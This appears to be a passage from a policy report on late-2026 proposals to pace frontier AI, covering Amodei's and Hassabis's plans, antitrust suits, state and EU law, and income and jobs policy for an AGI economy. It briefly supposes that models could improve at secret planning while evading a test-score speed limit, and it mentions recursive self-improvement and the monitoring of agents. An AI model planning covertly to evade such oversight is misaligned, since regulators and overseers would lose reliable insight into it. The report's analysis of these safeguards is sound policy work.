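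In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also pace progress at the frontier and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over its own development. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. He still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

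A speed limit on AI progress requires a way to measure it. METR's index of test scores is an obvious candidate, but it favours work that a computer can check. A company could stay within a limit on that index while its models got better at persuading people or planning in secret. Regulators would therefore have to combine any index with the judgement of people who had worked with the models, which would make the limit harder to enforce in court.

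### Who would write the rules

Many critics suspect that the largest companies would end up regulating themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning and preparing to go public. The leader gains most if everyone slows down together. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat".

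Employees of frontier laboratories had faced the same suspicion in July, when more than 1,100 of them signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. The AI Daily Brief lists regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its own regulator, among the criticisms they received. Other critics asked why the signatories wanted the government to stop work that their own companies could stop.

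The laboratories can reasonably answer that last question by saying that no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this dilemma, which Hassabis had raised at Stanford. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear reaction and argued that laboratories had to coordinate to survive it. An outside authority could make them all slow down at once.

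Hassabis's plan has some protection against capture. It would exempt small developers, so most of the cost would fall on the companies that critics accuse of seeking an advantage. Requiring companies to pay fees to a single standards body is also safer than letting each company hire its own tester. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to assess the securities they were selling, and could switch agencies if they didn't like the rating. A laboratory could not switch if there were only one standards body.

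The plan is more vulnerable to criticism for relying on the laboratories' expertise. Most people who understand frontier models work for the laboratories or used to, and the laboratories would help write the first tests. Open-source developers have particular reason to worry, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so cautious testers might hold them to a stricter standard. Congress could reduce the problem by setting a date after which laboratories no longer see the tests in advance. Karpf's argument is for stronger public control of the companies, so it doesn't support having no regulator.

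### Thirty days and rivals abroad

Thirty days is probably enough to run a large set of automated tests, but not to investigate a surprising result. METR and Redwood Research needed three weeks to examine just the system OpenAI used for monitoring its own agents, and METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. Experiments that test whether a model helps people with laboratory biology can take months, because participants have to learn techniques and grow cells.

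Testers could save time by working on unfinished versions of a model, since many of its abilities appear before training ends, but they would have to repeat the most important tests on the final version. A better rule would make 30 days the normal period and let the body extend it when testers find something they can't explain. Companies would lose the certainty they want, but a fixed deadline gives a laboratory with a troubling model a reason to answer questions slowly.

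Critics of a slowdown also warn that competitors abroad, particularly in China, would not wait. This objection is much weaker against a month of testing than against Amodei's plan. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks AI can handle grows by about 21% in 30 days. It grows about tenfold in a year, so American laboratories would lose much more ground if their research fell a full year behind schedule. During a month of testing, a laboratory could also keep training its next model, so the delays need not add up from one model to the next.

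Hassabis would apply the tests to foreign models too, so a Chinese company would have to submit a model before selling it to American customers. But the rule wouldn't stop a foreign government from using an untested model to attack American networks, and it would be hard to enforce against a model that anyone could download from a server overseas.

Amodei accepts that a slowdown must not hand the lead to authoritarian states. He wants to keep the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips, and he welcomed an agreement between the White House and China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it can't show how fast the other is training its models. That would take something like inspections of data centres. So foreign competition remains a serious objection to any long slowdown, though not to testing.

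### The antitrust dispute

Limits that companies agree among themselves may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Two carmakers may not agree to delay a better engine, and a court might treat an agreement to delay a better chatbot the same way. A good motive is not necessarily a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, because the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

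Amodei recognised the problem in his September essay. According to Constantin, he asked the US government either to mediate safety talks between competitors or to give narrow permission for them. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

Four consumers quoted both statements in a lawsuit on 18 September, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers who would get a worse product for their money.

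The case looks hard to win on the public evidence. Competitors may hold the same opinion, and even voice it on the same day, without agreeing to anything. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs have had to present facts that make an agreement plausible, beyond showing that companies behaved alike. Legg's "worth considering", for example, falls short of agreement. The subscribers would also have to show a loss, but METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster in 2026 than before. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's commitment is better evidence for them, but it concerned access for evaluators and didn't limit what OpenAI could sell.

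The suit also shows why a promise from the Justice Department would offer only partial protection. The department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to sue them over a plan, but it can't stop their customers from suing. Full immunity would probably require a law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This exemption would go well beyond the narrow permission Amodei described, and the administration dismissed the bid in October as "moat-digging."

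In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to organise safety talks. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, under a 1993 law, companies that register a joint research project with the government risk lower damages.

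Companies can probably share research on how to contain a dangerous model without much legal risk. An agreement on how fast to improve their products is far riskier, because it restricts what customers can buy. Hassabis's plan allows for "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs" if the situation becomes serious enough. The legally safest way to do that would be under a government order, because a company that obeys one isn't making a deal with its rivals.

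American permission wouldn't apply in Europe, where EU competition law also forbids agreements that restrict competition. Constantin observes that companies have nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver. Since 2004, they have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits justify it. The European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but its guidance doesn't bind the courts.

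### The law in late 2026

No US federal law required developers to pass a safety test before releasing a frontier model. The closest thing was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

The companies that signed the accord promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord isn't legally binding, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*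 reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

California had gone further with its frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, release a safety report with each new frontier model and normally report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic was earning about every eight minutes by September. New York's similar RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In December 2025, Trump had signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

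The European Union has the strictest rules of the three. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must test them against attack, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Constantin reports that the EU kept them unchanged when it simplified other parts of the Act in the summer of 2026. The simplification postponed many of the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027.

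The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of annualized September revenue would be about two billion dollars. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

| Rule | Position at the end of November 2026 | Must a model pass an outside test before release? |
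|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | No; the developer must test it |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No; the developer must publish a safety report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | No; companies promise audits |
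| Hassabis's standards body | Proposed in July 2026 | Not at first; later, yes |
| Amodei's legislation | Outlined in November 2026 | Testing and audits required |

Constantin criticises Amodei for never mentioning Europe, where much of what Amodei wanted was already law. That criticism is fair on testing and incident reports. But the AI Act doesn't place evaluators inside companies or limit how fast models may improve, so Amodei's plan would still add to European law.

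### Arguments from the October forecast

Hardly anyone used Hassabis's October forecast to argue for either more or less regulation. Dobler came close by moving from the forecast to the AI Act's deadlines, and Hunt came close by adding a general remark about institutions. Amodei's November proposals are based on the recent acceleration of AI research and would make sense even if Hassabis's dates were wrong.

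The clearest argument for restraint in the coverage came from Hassabis, in the interview where he made the forecast. His short timeline could support either side. It gives lawmakers less time to learn enough to write good rules, but if they wait until they understand the systems, those systems may arrive first.

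## Proposals for jobs, income and public services

In 2026, politicians, AI companies and economists published many plans to protect people's incomes if AI takes over much of their work. Most would give the public shares in AI companies, tax AI or its owners, or help workers find new jobs. Very little of this was law by early December. The United States had created investment accounts for newborn children, and it had run a small wage-insurance scheme until 2022. None of the proposed public funds could pay everyone enough to live on.

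All of these plans came out before Hassabis's October forecast. Amodei relied on his own view, in June, that another year or two of steady progress would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The work closest to Hassabis comes from the DeepMind Institute, which he helps to direct. Its July essay, *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), compares eleven policies by how they would affect people's welfare and control over their own lives, how easily a government could carry them out, and how well they would hold up in different economic conditions.

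### Public stakes and dividends

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious bill on 18 June. Companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. Sanders estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Seven commissioners would vote the shares and could block company decisions they thought would hurt the public.

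Axios lists several problems with the bill. It covers data centres, computing equipment and robotics as well as chatbots, so the government would own half of much of the technology industry. Existing investors, including ordinary people's pension funds, could lose half of their holdings. The fund also couldn't sell its shares, and the bill doesn't explain how it would pay a 5% dividend without selling them. The dividend is the most serious problem for a plan meant to help people soon, because fast-growing AI companies usually spend their cash on chips and data centres and pay shareholders little or nothing.

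President Trump was considering smaller stakes. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June he planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans shares in them, though no legal mechanism for it existed. He had already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM. If the companies agreed, he said, "the public will become very rich" (Fortune, 2026). By early July, Sam Altman was suggesting that each of the leading AI companies give 5% of its shares, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

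The main objection, raised by Abdullahi (2026) in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, is that the government would have a conflict of interest because it would both own shares in the companies and regulate them. If federal testers delayed a model, the government's shares could fall. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want this protection against regulation, as well as help with Chinese competition and weak profits.

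A tax on profits also gives the public a share of a company's income, but *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) gives some good reasons for a government to own shares. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but giving up a public stake would be harder. People may also feel that they have earned a dividend, unlike a government benefit. And when a company avoids tax to enrich its shareholders, the public would share in the gain.

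In April, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would include citizens who own no investments, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them. A little-known site, gentic.news, attributes a similar idea to Hassabis, with pension or sovereign wealth funds holding the stakes, but the site is too weak a source to establish his position.

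Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) would put shares into individual accounts. Under a 2025 law, the federal government already deposits $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic wants to make these accounts permanent, extend them to young adults and to workers whose jobs AI threatens, and let people withdraw money for retraining or relocation. The framework gives no cost estimate, but $1,000 for each of roughly 200 million working-age adults would total $200 billion.

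Anthropic admits that such accounts grow slowly. At 7% a year, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 by a child's eighteenth birthday, which would not help a parent who loses a job in 2029. Amodei notes that the accounts can currently hold only index funds, and Anthropic would like them to hold stakes in AI companies. But a fund that tracks the largest American companies already contains Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, so this change would matter less than it seems.

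### What a 5% stake would pay

Anthropic, for example, was worth about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, so a 5% public stake would have been worth about $87.5 billion. If the government had sold that stake and divided the money equally among 340 million Americans, each would have received a one-time payment of roughly $257.

If the government kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value every year, each person would get about $13 a year. Paying everyone $1,000 a year would cost $340 billion, which would require a fund of $6.8 trillion at the same payout rate. That is nearly the size of Sanders's fund, which explains why he wants half of each company. Stakes of 5% would add up to $6.8 trillion only if the companies were worth $136 trillion together, roughly twice the value of all the shares listed in the United States at the end of 2025.

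Even $1,000 a year is $83 a month. A yearly payment of $15,000, slightly below the poverty line for a single person, would require a fund of about $102 trillion. Public stakes therefore can't replace wages unless AI companies become many times more valuable than they are now, which could happen if AGI has the effects Hassabis expects. The stakes would then be worth the most when people most needed the money, which is a better argument for owning them than the size of the early dividends.

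### Taxes on AI and its owners

The federal government taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work, so it would collect less if AI moved income from employees to shareholders. In the most disruptive scenario that Dynan and colleagues model, AI adds one percentage point to yearly productivity growth for 30 years, and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Federal debt ends up 49% of GDP lower than it otherwise would be. If well-off people received part of that income as pay, the reduction would be 94% of GDP, because the government would tax the extra income at about 26% instead of 15%.

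Amodei would pay for long-term income support by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. OpenAI proposed higher capital gains taxes for top earners and a corporate tax on AI earnings in an April paper, according to The Decoder. The usual objection to such taxes is that people will invest less or invest abroad. Taxing only AI companies would also require officials to work out how much of a company like Amazon counts as AI. Raising the capital gains rate is simpler because that tax already exists.

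*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on customers' purchases of AI model output. The tax should be fairly easy to collect because AI companies already count tokens for billing. It would raise little at first. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in September, so a 10% surcharge would raise about $6.5 billion a year, or $19 for each American, even if customers bought as much as before. Businesses could avoid the tax by running a downloaded model on their own computers. A hospital that uses AI to help its doctors would also pay the same rate as a firm that uses it to replace staff.

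These taxes might pay for a universal basic income, in which the government gives everyone the same amount of cash. Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton both support one, according to Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI*. Dynan and colleagues estimate that giving everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. Much of the money would go to people who still had good jobs.

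A companion paper to the DeepMind Institute's essay, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, instead recommends a negative income tax as the centre of a "least regret" strategy. Under such a tax, the government pays people with low incomes and reduces the payment as they earn more. If the full payment were $15,000 and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone who earned $10,000 would receive another $10,000, and someone who earned $30,000 would receive nothing. The recommendation comes from an automated comparison of 24 policies, which is weaker evidence than a trial with real families.

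The United States held such trials between 1968 and 1982, and recipients worked somewhat less. In a recent guaranteed income trial that Altman helped fund, 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years and worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group. Dynan and colleagues note that the objection that payments reduce work is much weaker if there aren't enough jobs for people who want them. It would still be hard to pay people in time, because tax offices learn about last year's income and a person who lost a job in March needs money in April.

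### Wage insurance and retraining

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. An American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade replaced half the drop in pay for those aged 50 and over, for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year. The programme's authorisation lapsed, and it has not covered anyone who lost a job after 30 June 2022.

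Amodei and Anthropic want wage insurance for the AI era. Anthropic cites American evidence that the insurance pays for itself, because people return to work sooner, claim less unemployment benefit and pay more tax. The evidence from Canada and Germany is less encouraging. Critics worry that recipients will settle for poor jobs, and that two people on the same pay will be treated differently because one used to earn more. A harder problem would be deciding who lost a job because of AI. Congress could avoid this by covering everyone in a shrinking occupation, but that would cost more.

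Anthropic also proposes tax credits for companies that move employees into new roles instead of dismissing them. It acknowledges that the credits can keep unproductive firms in business and invite fraud, as a pandemic tax credit for keeping staff did.

Retraining has been studied extensively, and its effects are fairly modest. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* combines 56 randomised American studies. Offering people a place raised their employment rate by two to three percentage points and their earnings by about $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000 per person. A programme for a million people would cost about $13 billion and put an extra 20,000 to 30,000 of them in work, though the government would recover more than half the money through taxes and lower benefits. Short courses that employers help to design do better than average. But retraining works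 only if the new job lasts, and AGI in Hassabis's sense could do any new desk job too.

Anthropic designed its nearer-term measures for AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year. If unemployment reached 10%, its priority would be longer unemployment benefits that begin automatically, and it would support rules to slow job losses. Its plan is one of the most detailed from any company, but it is least definite about the kind of economy that AGI might produce. For unemployment above historical peaks, Anthropic lists options such as basic income and a sovereign wealth fund but isn't ready to recommend any of them.

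### Schools, skills and public services

In a May interview that the Israeli news site ynet reported in June, Hassabis said that people with taste, a sense of design, original thinking and the ability to combine different subjects would do extremely well over the next five years.

If Hassabis's forecast is right, his advice will soon be out of date, because AGI as he defines it would also be capable of original thinking. By October he expected it well before those five years were over. His advice is therefore more useful to someone choosing a job now than to a ministry planning a curriculum for children who started school in 2026 and will leave around 2039.

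Proposals for schools are less developed than those for income. OpenAI argued in April that people need access to AI to take part in the economy, much as they need literacy or electricity. Estonia began giving AI tools to upper-secondary pupils and their teachers in September 2025. Such a scheme can start quickly and would be useful with today's AI. But it also creates customers for the companies that recommend it, and it doesn't settle what pupils should learn if AI can do most office work.

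Young people's first jobs may need support sooner. Employers often train junior staff by giving them simple tasks, which AI can increasingly do. Dynan and colleagues point out that a firm has little reason to pay for training if the trainee may leave for a competitor, so governments might have to subsidise junior posts. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reports that some American states are considering or adopting related measures, including a "right to retraining" and rules that keep people involved in automated work.

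If AI left a permanent shortage of jobs, the government could also employ people directly. Dynan and colleagues think care for children and older people would suit this better than construction, which now needs more skill and equipment than it did in the 1930s. Three million such jobs paying $40,000 would cost $120 billion a year in wages. They cite a survey of 12,000 Americans about a future in which machines do nearly all paid work. Asked how to ensure people had an income, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs and 31% a universal cash payment. The main risks are that public jobs displace private ones and that people find them pointless.

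OpenAI suggested trials of a four-day week without loss of pay. In Britain, 61 companies took part in a trial in 2022 and most kept the shorter week afterwards, but they had volunteered and so may not be typical. A shorter week also creates openings for people displaced by AI only if they can do the work.

Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, thinks governments already know how to support people without work, because they do it for children, pensioners and others through benefits and public services. He is right that no new kind of payment is needed, but Anthropic notes that many states' unemployment systems were overwhelmed during the pandemic and took months to carry out emergency extensions. Replacing the software for these systems by 2028 would be useful with or without AGI.

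### Whether economists are paying attention

Hassabis complained to Axios in May that his economist friends weren't taking AGI seriously enough, and said, "That needs to change." He also worried that the discussion was largely confined to people in technology.

Some economists were taking the prospect of AGI seriously. In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek assumes that AGI and robots will eventually be able to do any cognitive or physical task, and asks how people would get an income that didn't depend on work. Google DeepMind has a director of AGI economics, Alex Imas.

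Hassabis has a better case that the usual scenarios are mild. In the most disruptive one that Dynan and colleagues examine, GDP after 30 years is 35% higher than it would otherwise be. Hassabis expects a century of change in a decade. Even Anthropic's "extreme" scenario, with growth of 15.4% a year and 12% unemployment, falls short of that.

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, doubts that such scenarios start from the right question. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), published on 3 December, she says that economists study how AI could raise productivity but rarely ask what the extra productivity would be for. An economy grows only if people want what it produces, and a machine that writes a thousand more reports adds little if nobody needs them. This is a good reason to doubt the growth figures, though workers could still lose their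 jobs to AI even if the economy grew slowly.

### What could be ready by 2028

| Measure | Enacted or tried | In place by 2028? | Worth having if AGI comes much later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public stakes in AI companies | Government stakes in Intel and IBM | Small stakes, yes; Sanders's fund, very unlikely | Yes, if small and bought at a fair price |
| Investment accounts | Enacted for newborns in 2025 | Yes, but the first children turn 18 in 2043 | Yes, since the money has longer to grow |
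| Higher capital gains tax | The tax exists | Yes, if Congress agrees | Yes, if the government needs the revenue |
| Token tax | No national example | Possibly | Doubtful, since it discourages useful work |
| Basic income of $15,000 | Small trials of cash payments | Very unlikely | Hard to justify at $5 trillion a year |
| Negative income tax | American trials, 1968 to 1982 | A small version, perhaps | Yes, as help for people on low incomes |
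| Wage insurance | Ran for some workers until 2022 | Yes | Yes, since trade and other technologies also cost jobs |
| Retraining tied to employers | Many programmes | Yes | Yes |
| AI tools in schools | Estonia, since 2025 | Yes | Yes, if pupils learn more with them |
| Public care jobs | Public jobs in the 1930s | A pilot | Yes, because the population is ageing |
| Four-day week | Company trials | More trials | Yes, where output holds up |

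Dynan and colleagues suggest starting useful programmes on a small scale now, so that Congress can expand them if the worst scenarios come true. Congress could also pass laws that take effect automatically when a chosen statistic crosses a threshold. This would save time in a crisis, but only if lawmakers chose the right statistic.

Anthropic would mainly use the unemployment rate to decide when measures begin. In Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario, that rate rises by only two percentage points, because many people who lose their jobs stop looking for work and are no longer counted as unemployed. From Anthropic's baseline of about 5%, unemployment would reach about 7%. Measures set to begin at 10% would never start, even though the economy would have lost 6% of its workers and owners of capital would have received all the gains.

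Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment. Anthropic advises governments to watch wages, the share of people in the labour force and workers' share of national income. A law with automatic triggers would need to include at least one of these measures, because unemployment could stay low while incomes fell.
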